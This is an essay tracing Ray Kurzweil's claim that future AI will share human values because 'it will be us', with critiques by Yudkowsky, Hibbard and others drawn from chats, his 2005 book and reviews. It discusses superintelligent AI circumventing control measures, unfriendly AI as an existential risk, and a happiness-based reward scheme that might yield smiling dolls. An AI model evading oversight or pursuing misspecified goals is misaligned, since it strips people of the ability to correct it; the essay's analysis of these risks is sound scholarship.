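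The argument works better for people with implants than for machines. Someone with an ear implant has human motives because the rest of the brain is still there, so the example doesn't show what would happen if the rest were gone. The lack of a sharp line between people with implants and machines doesn't make them alike, just as evening and night differ even though nobody can name the minute when one becomes the other. Ray's point also applies to the implants. If electronic thinking is naturally unlike ours, then so is the part of a merged mind that doubles every year.

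### "Not an alien invasion"

In his opening chapter of *Are We Spiritual Machines?*, Kurzweil says that the rise of intelligent machines is not an alien invasion, because the machines emerge from our own civilization. He had used the same phrase about a week before the book came out, in a public conversation with Vernor Vinge, the science fiction writer who popularized the idea of the Singularity. In the transcript, *Singularity Chat with Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil* (2002), their host, the magazine editor Gardner Dozois, kept pressing Kurzweil on why the machines would be kind.

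Kurzweil said that superintelligences would look to unenhanced people like "their transcendent servants". He said they could meet all of these people's needs with a trivial part of their capacity, and would honor their forebears. Dozois asked why the superintelligences should bother. Vinge quoted an answer he had heard from Yudkowsky a few years earlier, that the machines were originally designed to like us. Kurzweil answered that for a while, at least, they would want to preserve this knowledge, as we value things from our past. When Dozois pointed out that some people don't care about their heritage, or about other people, Kurzweil said he saw the new intelligence as human, an expression of human civilization.

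Yudkowsky's answer, as Vinge reported it, gives a reason for the machines' goodwill that somebody could try to put into practice, while Kurzweil's says only where the machines would come from. Computer viruses came out of human civilization too, and Kurzweil called them "human-made" a few minutes later, while discussing the dangers of self-replication. He did add that the machines would probably come from the more thoughtful parts of civilization, because the thoughtless parts wouldn't be able to build them. Dozois replied that people with immense power had sometimes used it with deliberate malice.

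Kurzweil and Ray can both be right about whether the machines would be "alien", because Kurzweil means where they come from and Ray means how they would think. Only Ray's sense is of much use for judging whether they would want what we want.

Later in the chat Kurzweil said that we are further from ants, in evolutionary terms, than our machines will be from us. "The early machines anyway," Vinge said, and Kurzweil agreed that this was a good point. Dozois asked about the machines that the machines build. Kurzweil answered that people would evolve into the machines, starting with nanobots in the capillaries of the brain. So the similarity he was counting on might hold only for the first generations of machines, and after that his argument depended on people merging with them.

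Dozois hoped that the first superhuman minds would be enhanced people and not pure machines. Vinge said that one could argue the reverse, because humans have so much "bloody baggage" that he wasn't sure which of them to trust with godlike power. His remark challenges the merger argument, which treats AI's descent from humans as reassuring. Kurzweil said the problem came more from replicators that aren't very bright, and the conversation moved on.

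### Yudkowsky and inevitability

Yudkowsky, who was in the audience, asked both guests what they would most want to say to the first team to build a self-improving AI or an enhanced human if that team were in the chatroom, and what moral duties came with the work. Vinge found it hard to think of surefire safety advice, but bet that arms races against the clock were the most likely to end in disaster. Kurzweil doubted that there would be such a clear threshold, but suggested "Respect your elders".

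Four days later, on 15 June, Yudkowsky wrote a long message to a mailing list about the Singularity. Another member, Ben Goertzel, had praised Kurzweil for wanting to nudge the Singularity in a better direction. Yudkowsky (2002), in *How Kurzweil lost the Singularity*, says that Kurzweil wants no such thing, and that whenever the two had spoken, Kurzweil had met the idea of influencing the Singularity with "blank incomprehension".

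Yudkowsky's explanation is that Kurzweil had gradually come to think whatever was easiest to defend in public. If Kurzweil agreed that some action would improve the odds of a good Singularity, a listener could reply that the Singularity might go wrong if nobody took that action. This would seem to weaken his case that the Singularity is coming and will be good, so, on this account, he argues against any such suggestion. For the same reason, Yudkowsky says, Kurzweil would never admit that a general understanding of intelligence might produce AI sooner than modeling the brain would.

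Yudkowsky's objection about inevitability would stand even if every date in Kurzweil's forecast proved right. He expected superhuman AI too, though he thought the forecast was wrong in places. In particular, he thought it treated superhuman AI as one more product of industry that would leave the pace of progress much as it was.

Kurzweil's evidence is that computing has improved smoothly through wars and depressions, whatever particular people did. This may be a good reason to expect a certain amount of computing power by a given year. But it is very weak evidence about what goals the machines will have, because the trend would look the same whether or not their designers had chosen those goals carefully. Kurzweil often compares technology to a gas, which behaves predictably although its molecules don't, but the behavior of a powerful AI might depend on a single decision by one team.

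Treating the good outcome as settled can also do harm that an ordinary mistake about a date does not. People who believe AI will be good anyway will do less work to make it good, and if its goodness depends on that work, their belief makes a good outcome less likely.

Yudkowsky's message is one critic's account, and it rests partly on private conversations that nobody else can check. He also wasn't neutral, since he worked for the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, hoped Kurzweil's readers would find it, and wanted people to take up its cause. One part of his account can be compared with a transcript, which supports the gist but not all the details. He says that Kurzweil predicted superhuman AI in 2029 and then said that the Singularity wouldn't begin to "tear the fabric of human understanding" until 2040. In *Singularity Chat with Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil*, Kurzweil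 gives the mid-2040s, and the year 2040 comes from Yudkowsky's question. Yudkowsky also leaves out Kurzweil's explanation that a machine able to pass the Turing test would still have to multiply, improve and combine with nanotechnology.

The closest Kurzweil came to an answer was four months before the message, in *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (2002). More worries there that people will treat the Singularity as a kind of salvation that others will bring about. He calls them "Passive Singularitarians" and compares them to advocates of longer life who don't exercise or eat well because they expect medicine to cure aging in time. Kurzweil says he shares this antipathy. He warns that technology could go wrong on the way to the Singularity, with "profoundly disturbing consequences", and says we need to keep our eye on "the ethical ball".

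That makes it unlikely that Kurzweil simply failed to understand. In the same reply, though, he calls halting progress "essentially impossible" and compares ethical and legal obstacles to stones in a river, which the water flows around. In these years he seems to have thought that the technology was inevitable but its benefits only likely. In 1999 he had given a planet like ours only a better than even chance. So Yudkowsky exaggerates when he says that Kurzweil's whole outlook leaves no room for action.

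His case is stronger on AI in particular. Kurzweil could name guidelines and a server design for nanobots, and the people who had proposed them, but on the values of superhuman machines he pointed to their human origins and gave some advice about elders. During the June chat a programmer asked how people like him could help with research leading to the Singularity. Kurzweil said it would emerge from thousands of smaller advances. He mentioned molecular computing, brain research, software techniques and communications, but no work on the machines' values.

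## 2005: what The Singularity Is Near says about AI's values and dangers

Kurzweil improvised his answers in the 2002 chat, but in *The Singularity Is Near* he had more than 600 pages to give a considered one. On page 30, near the end of the first chapter, he explains why he expects AI to be human. He discusses what could go wrong with it in chapter 8, which begins on page 391.

### What makes the machines human

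Kurzweil says it is hard to see past the Singularity, but he thinks we can still say a few things about life afterwards. He considers the most important to be that the new intelligence will continue to represent human civilization, which he regards as already a joint civilization of people and machines. In other words, he writes, "future machines will be human, even if they are not biological."

The second statement goes further than the first, since sewers and nuclear missiles are part of human civilization without being human. Kurzweil gives two reasons to think that machine minds will belong to it in the way people do.

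Kurzweil gives two reasons for calling future intelligence human. The first is descent, since he expects even nonbiological intelligence to derive from biological design. The second is how he defines "human". In 1999 he had written that the answer depends on the definition, and he now says that the urge to extend our physical and mental reach beyond its present limits will stay human. In *Questions and Answers*, a page on the book's website, he says that some observers define humans by their limitations, while he prefers to define us as the species that succeeds in getting past them. In chapter 7 he refers to a civilization instead of a species, because he considers species a biological concept and thinks our merger with machines will take us beyond biology.

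A machine could meet Kurzweil's definition of human without being good for people. Conquerors have always wanted to extend their reach, and an AI that took the Earth apart to build more computers would be overcoming its limits. That AI might well count as human, even though it would destroy the planet people live on.

Kurzweil also makes the stronger claim that the civilization to come will in many ways be a better example of what we regard as human than ours is. He argues in chapter 7 that much human thought is petty and derivative and that moments like Einstein's discovery of general relativity are rare, but he expects our mostly nonbiological successors to have such moments far more often. His examples are all of genius, and since some geniuses have been unkind, they don't show that these successors would be kind.

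In his remarks on religion, Kurzweil argues that as systems evolve they become more intelligent, more beautiful and more capable of love, and so move closer to the qualities that people ascribe to God. This resembles the old hope that goodness comes with intelligence. He offers little support for it, and evolution has also produced parasites. The argument may explain some of his confidence about AI, but he doesn't mention it when he discusses AI's dangers.

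Kurzweil qualifies the likeness between us and the machines in one place. He says some human emotions suit our frail bodies, and he expects machines with much tougher bodies to have some different ones. He doesn't say which. Losing the fear of heights would matter little, but sympathy for people who are ill or hurt may also come partly from having a body that can be ill or hurt.

### Molly fears becoming a pet

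Kurzweil admits in chapter 1 that merging will not reassure people who want to stay unenhanced and still keep their place at the top of the intellectual food chain. He repeats the reply he gave Dozois in 2002, that the superhuman minds will seem to them like devoted servants.

Kurzweil then tests the reply in a dialogue. Molly, now a woman of 2004, has heard about the Singularity and wants time to prepare by polishing her résumé for "the powers that be" and perhaps erasing a few documents in which she insulted machines. George, speaking from 2048, tells her that the machines will find the documents anyway but are very understanding, which doesn't entirely reassure her.

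George offers to be Molly's assistant. She suspects that he will keep her happy and tell her nothing. He answers that she can understand what he is doing if she really wants to, but she would have to be enhanced first. If she prefers to stay as she is, he promises to be devoted to her anyway, though she won't be able to check what he is doing.

Charles Darwin, another guest, points out that machines as intelligent as people will be able to design their own successors. Ned Ludd, the legendary leader of the Luddites, adds that people will then no longer be part of the process, and asks how the machines will treat the humans they came from. Kurzweil, who appears as Ray, expects them to have great respect for their biological heritage. George goes further and calls it reverence.

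Molly says, "I'll be your revered pet," and adds that this isn't what she had in mind. Ned says Kaczynski predicted the same thing, that people would become contented pets but not free, and neither Ray nor George answers him.

Molly next expects pressure to give up her biological body, because the matter and energy she uses could run a billion virtual Mollys and Georges. Ray replies that she uses only a tiny fraction of what is available, and that the whole biosphere amounts to less than a millionth of the matter and energy in the solar system. He thinks the biosphere will be well worth keeping, just as people today try to preserve the rain forest. Molly says this is just what she was afraid of, because she doesn't think we are doing very well with the rain forest.

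Ray's point that keeping the biosphere would take few resources helps if the machines care about people at least a little. If they don't care at all, even a small saving could be worth having. Darwin also observes that the biosphere contains a lot of carbon, which Kurzweil expects nanobots to be built from. George assures them that keeping the biosphere "has been the consensus for at least several years now", but he is speaking only three years after Kurzweil's date for the Singularity, so the consensus has not had long to be tested.

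Kurzweil plainly understood the worry and wrote good jokes about it, but the only evidence in the dialogue that the machines will be kind is one machine's assurance.

Ned makes a better objection at the end of chapter 5, asking how the superintelligences can be human if they won't eat, breathe or reproduce through sex. Ray says people will merge with their technology, and that extending our reach has always been part of being human. Ned answers that this is like saying we are basically bacteria, since we evolved from them too.

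Ray largely accepts the comparison. He agrees that a person is a collection of cells and a product of evolution, and says that bacteria were fated to evolve into a species that creates technology, as we are fated to evolve into the intelligence of the Singularity. This fits his story of progress but hardly supports the merger argument. People evolved from bacteria and carry trillions of them, yet we don't share their values and we readily kill them with antibiotics.

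One important difference, which Kurzweil mentions, is that evolution produced us from bacteria blindly, whereas engineers will study human intelligence and copy it on purpose. More of it might therefore survive, but how much more depends on how much they copy. Earlier in the same chapter, Kurzweil writes that AI will draw on a mixed set of tools, some taken from the brain, some only inspired by it, and some unrelated to it.

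Just before Ned's objection, Kurzweil imagines two bacteria having the same conversation two billion years ago. One, a futurist, predicts that cells will band together into huge societies that make music. Its friend worries that these societies may destroy everything. The futurist replies that the outcome isn't certain but it thinks they will make it through, and that nobody has to worry about the downside for a couple of billion years anyway.

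### Nanobots and three and a half hours

Chapter 8, on danger, begins with the danger posed by people. Kurzweil imagines web articles on how to build an atomic bomb or alter the smallpox virus, and warns that such information gives power to those whose values are hostile to the rest of society. He also explains why he had written so little on the subject before. In the mid-1980s he left engineered diseases out of his first book because he didn't want to hear on the radio one day that an attacker had got the idea from him.

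The danger he works out most carefully is a nanobot that doesn't stop copying itself. He estimates that the Earth's living matter contains about 10^45 carbon atoms and that one nanobot would need about a million of them. The rest is arithmetic:

10^45 ÷ 10^6 = 10^39 nanobots to use up all the carbon;

2^130 ≈ 10^39, so one nanobot would have to double 130 times;

130 × 100 seconds ≈ three and a half hours.

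The hundred seconds is the shortest copying time that the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas thought possible. Kurzweil then corrects the answer, because nanobots are small and can't travel fast. The destruction would spread outward from where it started, and he thinks it would probably take weeks to circle the globe.

He describes a worse attack, in which the nanobots spend those weeks spreading quietly, using only one carbon atom in every thousand trillion, and begin multiplying in earnest once they are everywhere. They would then need only about fifty more doublings, or roughly ninety minutes. He concludes that people must have a defense in place before such an attack becomes possible, and proposes a kind of immune system made of protective nanobots.

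Kurzweil and Freitas disagree about whether the protective nanobots would have to copy themselves. Freitas thinks factories placed in advance could make enough of them. Kurzweil thinks this will work at first, but that the nanobots will eventually need to multiply on the spot. Bill Joy had objected that such a defense might attack the world it was supposed to protect. Kurzweil answers that the human immune system sometimes attacks the body, in autoimmune disease, but nobody would choose to live without one.

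Kurzweil also looks for ways to beat other safeguards, including rules from the Foresight Institute and the central server that would hold the nanobots' copying instructions. An attacker might alter the nanobots so that they pass the instructions on to their copies. Designers could respond by giving each nanobot too little memory to hold the full instructions, and the attacker could then add more. Encryption might help, but people copy protected music files all the time. He concludes that every safeguard works only up to a certain level of sophistication, so the defenders have to stay at least a step ahead.

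### Each danger guards against the one before

Kurzweil next surveys the dangers that could end human life, which he calls existential risks, a term he takes from Bostrom. Nuclear war was the first that people created, and he thinks an engineered virus may now be another. He expects the danger from malicious viruses to end in the 2020s, when medical nanobots can destroy any virus. Nanobots then become the danger, until strong AI is intelligent enough to defend people against them. He then writes that unfriendly AI "will itself present an even more compelling existential risk".

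Kurzweil himself ranks AI as more dangerous than the nanobots that could consume all life within weeks. He describes a pattern in which each new technology protects people from the last one, but the pattern breaks down with strong AI because nothing comes after it in his forecast.

In *Questions and Answers*, a questioner asks Kurzweil what will protect us from a pathological AI, and he says it would have to be an even more intelligent AI. The questioner compares this to the old story in which the universe rests on a turtle, which stands on another turtle, and so on all the way down, and asks what happens if the more intelligent AI is unfriendly too. Kurzweil replies that, historically, the civilization with the most advanced technology prevails, and says his overall strategy is in chapter 8.

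The historical lesson that the more advanced side usually wins doesn't help Kurzweil's case, because that side would usually win even if it were unfriendly. More advanced civilizations have harmed the people they defeated.

In the same survey, Kurzweil says that we can't rely on trial and error with existential risks, because nobody gets a second try. He agrees that people need the greatest possible confidence in their strategies, but opposes giving up whole technologies to get it. He is less worried about other risks, such as physics experiments that might set off a chain reaction, and the possibility that our world is a simulation that someone will switch off. He suggests that we try to be interesting, so that whoever is watching the simulation wants to keep it running.

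### An intelligence that nobody can control

After viruses and nanobots, Kurzweil turns to robots that match and then exceed our own intelligence. He repeats his question from 2000 about whether we could count on them to stay friendly, and this time he discusses it, under the heading "Strong AI". He reminds the reader, in parentheses, that he counts intelligence derived from human civilization as human. He then says that the dangers are profound because AI amplifies intelligence, and that intelligence is "inherently impossible to control", so the methods for controlling nanobots would fail.

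This follows from what he said about nanobots. The central server works only because nanobots aren't intelligent enough to get around it. He had already written in chapter 5 that people can at least try to manage nanotechnology, but that superintelligence by its nature can't be controlled.

He then mentions Yudkowsky's friendly AI. He calls such proposals useful for discussion, but says nobody today can devise a strategy that will "absolutely ensure" that future AI has human ethics and values.

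That is a much higher standard than Kurzweil sets for nanobot safeguards. He shows how an attacker could defeat each one, yet still recommends building several because partial protection is worth having. By the same reasoning, work on friendly AI would presumably be worthwhile even if it only improved the odds.

Kurzweil's argument has a second difficulty. He thinks control will fail because a clever machine can get around any barrier. This is a good argument against locking up an AI that wants to get out. But Yudkowsky was proposing to design an AI that wants what is good for people, and a machine has no reason to get around its own wishes. Bostrom later argued that an intelligent agent would try to protect its wishes. Building the AI Yudkowsky proposed might still prove too hard, but for a different reason from the one Kurzweil gives.

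He returns to the subject twelve pages later, in a section headed "Protection from 'Unfriendly' Strong AI". He credits Yudkowsky with extensive work on how an AI able to rewrite itself could remain friendly to biological people. He also reports Yudkowsky's argument that the work is urgent because nobody can recall a self-improving AI, so its makers must "get it right the first time". Three years earlier, Yudkowsky had complained that Kurzweil did not understand such ideas. By 2005 Kurzweil could state them clearly, but he did not adopt them.

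### Open markets and "it will be us"

Kurzweil's own proposal takes up one paragraph, which begins by admitting that there will be no absolute protection against strong AI. He believes technology is most likely to embody widely held human values in an open, free-market system, where progress comes in small steps that must each win market acceptance, though he calls this argument "subtle". He says strong AI is emerging from many projects and will be deeply integrated into society's infrastructure and our bodies and brains. He then makes the merger argument in a single sentence, saying that AI "will reflect our values because it will be us". He ends by warning that secret government programs and underground development would make the dangerous uses of AI more likely to prevail.

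Kurzweil doesn't explain the subtle part, but *Questions and Answers* suggests what he may have had in mind. People once objected to the plow, he writes, but they kept using it because it met their needs, and for every technology people adopt, they discard many others. He expects to reach the Singularity in the same way, through many small steps that each look harmless.

Companies learn something from markets about what people want, and a company whose AI insulted or cheated its customers might lose them. But customers judge a product by what it does for them now. They may not notice or mind if it harms somebody else, and they can't reject it for something it will do only after it becomes much more powerful. A series of harmless-looking steps could still lead to a terrible outcome, because buyers judge the steps one at a time.

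The proposal also conflicts with two points Kurzweil has already made. Markets rely on trial and error, which he ruled out for existential risks about twenty pages earlier. They also rely on being able to withdraw a bad product, but in the paragraph just before the proposal he reports that nobody can recall a self-improving AI.

He could reply that the market will have plenty of time. In chapter 5 he rejects the idea that runaway growth would begin as soon as AI reached the human level. He says that a hundred people from a shopping mall wouldn't get far if asked to improve human intelligence, and would probably have trouble building a simple computer. A hundred scientists and engineers would do better, but a machine that had just passed the Turing test would be more like the people from the mall. So he expects the 2030s to be a period of consolidation, in which machines gradually master every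 skill, and he puts the explosive growth in the mid-2040s.

The merger argument depends heavily on this delay. If Kurzweil is right about it, people have perhaps fifteen years to notice problems and connect their brains to the machines. If he is wrong, the first strong AI could get far ahead of everyone while still a separate machine, and by his own account it could not be controlled. He gives reasons for the delay, but he doesn't say what would protect people if it were short.

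Kurzweil himself shows that putting AI into brains isn't automatically safe either. He asks who will control the nanobots, and imagines a government, an extremist group or a clever individual slipping trillions of them into the water supply to watch people and influence their thoughts. He adds that software viruses could take over nanobots people already had. Later in the chapter he says that governments will sometimes have a legitimate need to monitor the software running in people's heads. These scenarios suggest that an AI in your brain might reflect your values, but might also reflect those of whoever last gained access to its software.

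### "If this sounds vague, it is"

Kurzweil ends the chapter with a program for defending against all three technologies. He prefaces it with a remark by the astronomer Seth Shostak, who says that we came from something like goldfish and didn't kill all the goldfish, and that perhaps the AIs will feed us once a week. Shostak seems to mean this as reassurance, though it is more or less what Molly feared in chapter 1.

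Kurzweil's most urgent recommendation is a great increase in spending on defensive technology, and he says he has asked Congress for tens of billions of dollars a year. He wants most of it to go to antiviral medicine for now, with spending on nanotechnology and AI defenses to rise as each becomes feasible. He also recommends faster approval of new medicines, random blood tests around the world to catch unknown diseases early, and stronger international bodies like the World Health Organization. He allows that a temporary halt to research may sometimes be needed. In the 1970s biologists stopped work on gene splicing for ten months while they agreed on safety guidelines, and Kurzweil reports no accidents in the thirty years since.

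AI is the last of the nine points, and Kurzweil begins it by saying that the measures in the first eight will be inadequate. His main strategy is to make it more likely that future machines will hold "our values of liberty, tolerance, and respect for knowledge and diversity". He thinks the best way to do this is to encourage those values in society now. "If this sounds vague, it is," he writes. He sees no purely technical alternative, because a greater intelligence will always get around measures that a lesser one devised.

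This is more modest than saying that AI will share our values because it will be us, and in some ways more sensible. If the machines will take after us, it matters what we are like, and people can do something about that. The advice also partly answers Yudkowsky's charge that Kurzweil's outlook leaves people nothing to do.

The word "our" raises a problem, though. Much of chapter 8 concerns people who don't hold the values on Kurzweil's list. He writes about Islamist terrorists who want to undo democracy and women's rights, and about governments that use terrorism as an excuse for tyranny. These people could merge with machines too, and an AI that grew out of them would also reflect its creators' values. In the program's last paragraph, he repeats his concession from 2000 that people don't seem to agree on what human values should be.

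In what Kurzweil calls the transbiological phase, machine intelligence will be closely joined to biological intelligence, and he says the values of its creators will govern how we use these greater powers. In the postbiological era that eventually follows, nearly all intelligence will be machine intelligence, and he says only that "it is to be hoped that our values will remain influential". He calls the strategy "certainly not foolproof", but the main one we have.

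These sentences come a few pages after Kurzweil's confident claim that AI will be us, and they weaken it considerably. If AI will be us, we shouldn't need to hope that our values will influence it. Kurzweil seems to recognize that a mind could begin as one of us and later want something else. He doesn't say what might cause this or how anyone could tell it was happening.

Near the end of the chapter's discussion of AI, Molly asks Ray about strong AI. This follows a long talk about nanobots, in which Darwin gets Ray to admit that a hacker might turn the protective ones into destroyers. Ray tells Molly the good news is that strong AI will protect us from malevolent nanotechnology. When Ned adds, "Assuming it's on our side," Ray answers, "Indeed."

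### How much space AI gets

Chapter 8 runs to 36 pages, but its two sections on strong AI and the last point of the program together total fewer than 600 words. A few scattered sentences also address the subject. Kurzweil devotes more words to the chance that someone might switch off our simulated world than to the section about protection from unfriendly AI.

Kurzweil's discussions of nanobots and AI differ more in detail than in length. For nanobots he gives the number of copies, the time each would take and a plan of attack, and then a series of defenses with the weaknesses of each. For AI he doesn't describe how any disaster might happen. Nor does he say what an unfriendly AI would want, how it might come to want it, or what people would see first. He rates AI as the greater danger, but a reader who judged by the level of detail would be much more worried about nanobots.

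Some of this is understandable. No formula predicts what a new kind of mind will want the way one predicts how fast something doubles. By 2005 engineers had proposed safeguards for nanotechnology that Kurzweil could describe and criticize, while few people were working on the goals of AI. He also expected the dangers to arrive in order, with viruses first and AI last. But Yudkowsky's work was available, and Kurzweil had evidently read some of it. He didn't examine any of it the way he examined the central server.

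Chapter 9, where Kurzweil answers his critics, doesn't fill this gap. In chapter 1 he promises to return there to people's alarm at machines more intelligent than they are. Chapter 9 opens with a list of thirteen criticisms, on subjects such as the limits of exponential growth, the slow progress of software and whether a computer can be conscious. Most are reasons why the machines might never arrive or might not really think, and none is that intelligent machines might not be good to us.

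### The merger argument in five steps

Kurzweil's case for expecting AI to share our values is spread across chapters 1, 5, 7 and 8. He argues, roughly, that machines are us because they come from us and will be inside us, and that they will therefore have our values. He also treats the market as a separate reason to expect this.

1. Origin: machine intelligence will come out of human civilization, and partly out of the study of the human brain. Kurzweil argues for this at length, with evidence about brain scanning and models of brain regions. The general point that people will build the machines hardly needs an argument. How much of their design will come from the brain is less certain, since he expects engineers to use other methods as well.

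2. Embedding: AI will spread through the things people depend on and then into their bodies and brains, until the machine part of each mind far exceeds the biological part. He argues for this too, and much of the book is a defense of the forecast. The argument is about what will become possible and what people will want to buy. He says much less about why AI should enter our brains before it becomes dangerous outside them.

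3. Market selection: because each small step has to win acceptance, an open market will favor technology that embodies widespread human values. Kurzweil only states this. He says that he believes it and that the argument is subtle, and the examples of the plow and the cell phone show that people adopt useful things, which is a different claim.

4. Identity: the resulting intelligence will be human, and will be us. He argues for this in part. He offers his definition of humanity, and in chapter 7 he repeats his slippery slope argument from 2002, with nanobots added to the implants. If a person with ten nanobots in the brain is still human, he sees no reason to draw the line at 500 million, or at 650 million. For machines that were never people, he has only descent and the definition.

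5. Shared values: because AI will be us, it will reflect our values. Kurzweil states this and gives no argument for it. The whole inference rests on the word "because" in one sentence of chapter 8, and his definition of humanity can't supply what is missing, since it mentions no values except the wish to go beyond our limits.

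## October 2005: Hibbard's review and the charge of circularity

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, questioned that sentence within weeks of the book's publication. He was the principal author of several data visualization programs and had written the book *Super-Intelligent Machines* (Muehlhauser, *Bill Hibbard on Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, 2015). In early October 2005, a member of a mailing list about the Singularity asked whether anyone had "significant" differences with Kurzweil. Hibbard replied the next day with a review he had posted on Amazon, giving the book four stars out of five (*RE: Kurzweil reviewed in the Wall Street Journal*, 2005). Later that month he expanded it for his website as *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil* (2005).

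Hibbard agrees with much of the book. He expects the technology to arrive, welcomes longer lives and greater intelligence, and calls Kurzweil the main person teaching the public about them. But he complains that Kurzweil doesn't adequately discuss the dangers of AI or the defenses against it. He is puzzled that the pages on disaster scenarios cover engineered genes and nanobots but not AI.

### Which of us?

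Hibbard responds to the claim that AI will reflect our values because it will be us by asking, "But which of us?" He answers that it will be the wealthy and powerful at first, and the rest of us later "if they allow it".

Hibbard thinks that unregulated AI would extend existing military and economic competition. The gap between winners and losers would grow until some people were further above others in intelligence than people now are above their pets. One of Kurzweil's basic principles is respect for human consciousness, but Hibbard points out that we don't show pets the respect we show people. Molly worried about becoming a pet of the machines, whereas Hibbard worries that ordinary people will become pets of enhanced ones. He takes some comfort from a remark in Kurzweil's book by Leon Furth, a former national security adviser to Vice President Al Gore, that most Americans would not "simply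 sit still" while an elite uploaded itself into paradise.

Hibbard explains why the gap matters so much to him in an essay from that July, *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* (2005). He sees a long trend toward equality, including the end of slavery and the spread of democracy and public schooling, and thinks it depends partly on people being roughly equal in intelligence. He argues that even the chess champion Garry Kasparov differs from other people mainly in skills that computers had already matched, while the skills he shares with everyone were still far beyond any computer. Much more intelligent minds would end this rough equality, whether they were machines or people with machines in their heads.

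Hibbard also argues in the essay that we have to accept the motives evolution gave people but can choose those we give machines. The threats he lists include enhanced people who keep their "natural human selfishness and xenophobia". He thinks it would be very dangerous to give machines human emotions such as anger and jealousy. So he would find the merger argument alarming even if it were sound, because an AI with our values would have our bad ones too.

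Kurzweil could reply that new technology soon becomes cheap. A later reviewer, Williams (2011), makes this point in *The Singularity Is Near by Ray Kurzweil* about televisions and video recorders, which only some people could afford at first. The reply is reasonable for televisions, because early buyers couldn't use them to stop other people from buying one. People with vastly enlarged minds might be able to stop others from enlarging theirs, which is presumably why Hibbard adds "if they allow it".

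### Bombs and a virus

Hibbard then applies Kurzweil's reasoning to nuclear weapons. We build and control them, so by the same argument their control reflects our values, and we could leave them unregulated. Hardly anyone would accept that, so human origin and control can't be enough to make a technology safe.

Much of the AI that people already depended on in 2005 ran outside the brain. This weakens one reply Kurzweil could make, that bombs have no values and don't live in our brains. In a talk that November, published by the Council on Foreign Relations as *An Exponentially Expanding Future From Exponentially Shrinking Technology* (2005), he said that civilization would grind to a halt if every AI program stopped. His examples included programs that guide weapons, catch credit card fraud and invest billions of dollars. Each serves whoever runs it, even when that harms other people, as guided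 weapons do.

The longer version of the review adds an objection about markets. Kurzweil had recommended an open free market for AI and warned against secretive government programs. Hibbard is sure that Kurzweil wouldn't have wanted an open market in nuclear weapons, and cites a more recent example from the New York Times of 17 October. Scientists had reconstructed the influenza virus that killed 50 million people in 1918, and the US government had put its full genome in a public database. In *A recipe for destruction*, Kurzweil and Joy (2005) called this "extremely foolish". They argued that an attacker could make the virus more easily than an atomic bomb, without plutonium, and could kill tens of millions with it.

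Hibbard overstates what the two men asked for when he says they prefer secretive government programs for viruses. They wanted scientific organizations to agree internationally on limits on such publications, and suggested sharing the genome with scientists who could give suitable security assurances. They also wanted a discussion of what governments, scientists and industry should each do. But they did want to restrict access, and Kurzweil ranked AI as a greater danger than viruses, so he needed to explain why openness was right for AI but not for influenza.

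He might have said that few people need the recipe for a deadly virus, while AI is useful to nearly everyone, so people would lose much more if AI were restricted. But that would not show that leaving AI to the market is safe.

Hibbard's faith in government control is also open to doubt. Kurzweil reports in his book that President Kennedy put the chance of all-out nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at between 33 and 50 percent, so governments may have avoided nuclear disaster partly by luck. Still, that seems a better argument for managing dangerous technology more carefully than for leaving it to customers.

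### AI that doesn't want to escape

Kurzweil claims that no purely technical strategy can work, because a greater intelligence will always get around a lesser one's measures. Hibbard's most important objection is that this is false if we design the greater intelligence "to not want to circumvent protective measures". Yudkowsky's idea of friendly AI is similar, though the two men disagreed about how to achieve it.

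In 2001 Hibbard had published a plan in which engineers would first build simple machines that learn to recognize happiness in human faces, voices and body language. They would then use what these machines had learned as the basic motive of much more intelligent ones, which would find human happiness rewarding and human unhappiness the opposite. By July 2005 he had refined the plan so that the machines would aim at people's long-term satisfaction with their lives and give most attention to the least happy, as parents do with the child who needs them most. A machine would add to its own computing power only if it predicted that this would make people happier.

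Critics answered that such a machine might fill the world with smiling dolls. Hibbard thought this absurd because it assumes that people are better than a superintelligent machine at telling a happy person from a doll. Yudkowsky, who quotes the 2001 plan in *Magical Categories*, thought the plan could go badly wrong.

The critics seem to have the stronger argument. A very intelligent machine would know that a doll isn't happy, but it might still prefer dolls if its training had taught it to want smiles.

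Hibbard later seems to have changed his mind about some of this. *The Reductionist Apocalypse*, his list of his writings, includes a 2012 piece called *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*. Later that year, Yudkowsky's institute gave him its prize for the best paper on AI safety at a conference.

Hibbard's answer to Kurzweil was good in principle, but he had not shown that anyone knew how to build such a machine. He also expected some people to build machines with bad values, and proposed that well-designed AIs help find and eliminate those machines. As he pointed out, this is much like Kurzweil's plan for defending against hostile nanobots. Both plans have the weakness that the defenders must stay ahead of the attackers.

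### Did Kurzweil reply?

Kurzweil was due to speak at a Singularity Summit at Stanford in May 2006. Hibbard (2006), in *the Singularity Summit and regulation of AI*, complained that none of the speakers seemed likely to argue for government regulation of intelligent machines. He quoted "it will be us" again and replied that "the values of some humans have led to much misery for other humans". He thought the ethicist James Hughes would have been the obvious person to argue for regulation. Hughes (2006), in *Re: the Singularity Summit and regulation of AI*, strongly agreed that the idea had received too little attention.

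Another reader suggested that Hibbard submit questions to the organizers, and he did so that afternoon in *two questions for Ray Kurzweil* (Hibbard, 2006). He asked whether we could avoid the control problem by designing AI that cares more about human happiness than about its own freedom. He also asked whether Kurzweil agreed that most people might not want a society in which some were radically more intelligent than others and just as competitive as before. Hibbard's list of his writings includes several public exchanges with other people, but no answer from Kurzweil.

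In remarks published later that year, Kurzweil (2006) came close to answering Hibbard, though he didn't mention him. He again granted that people could do little against a hostile system more intelligent than themselves, and repeated that this is not an alien invasion and that there will be one civilization. But he now said that this civilization needs to embody "the best of human values". The word "best" partly concedes Hibbard's point, since it implies that some human values are worse than others. Kurzweil didn't say who would choose the best ones or how they would get into the machines. He admitted that his solution wasn't foolproof, but called it the best we can do.

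In a January interview with ACM Ubiquity (2006), Kurzweil had said that many of his critics wanted to defend the dignity of human intelligence, so they searched physics, mathematics or biology for some reason why machines could never match it. He said critics had raised issues worth thinking through, but he still thought his basic theory was correct and hadn't changed his predicted dates.

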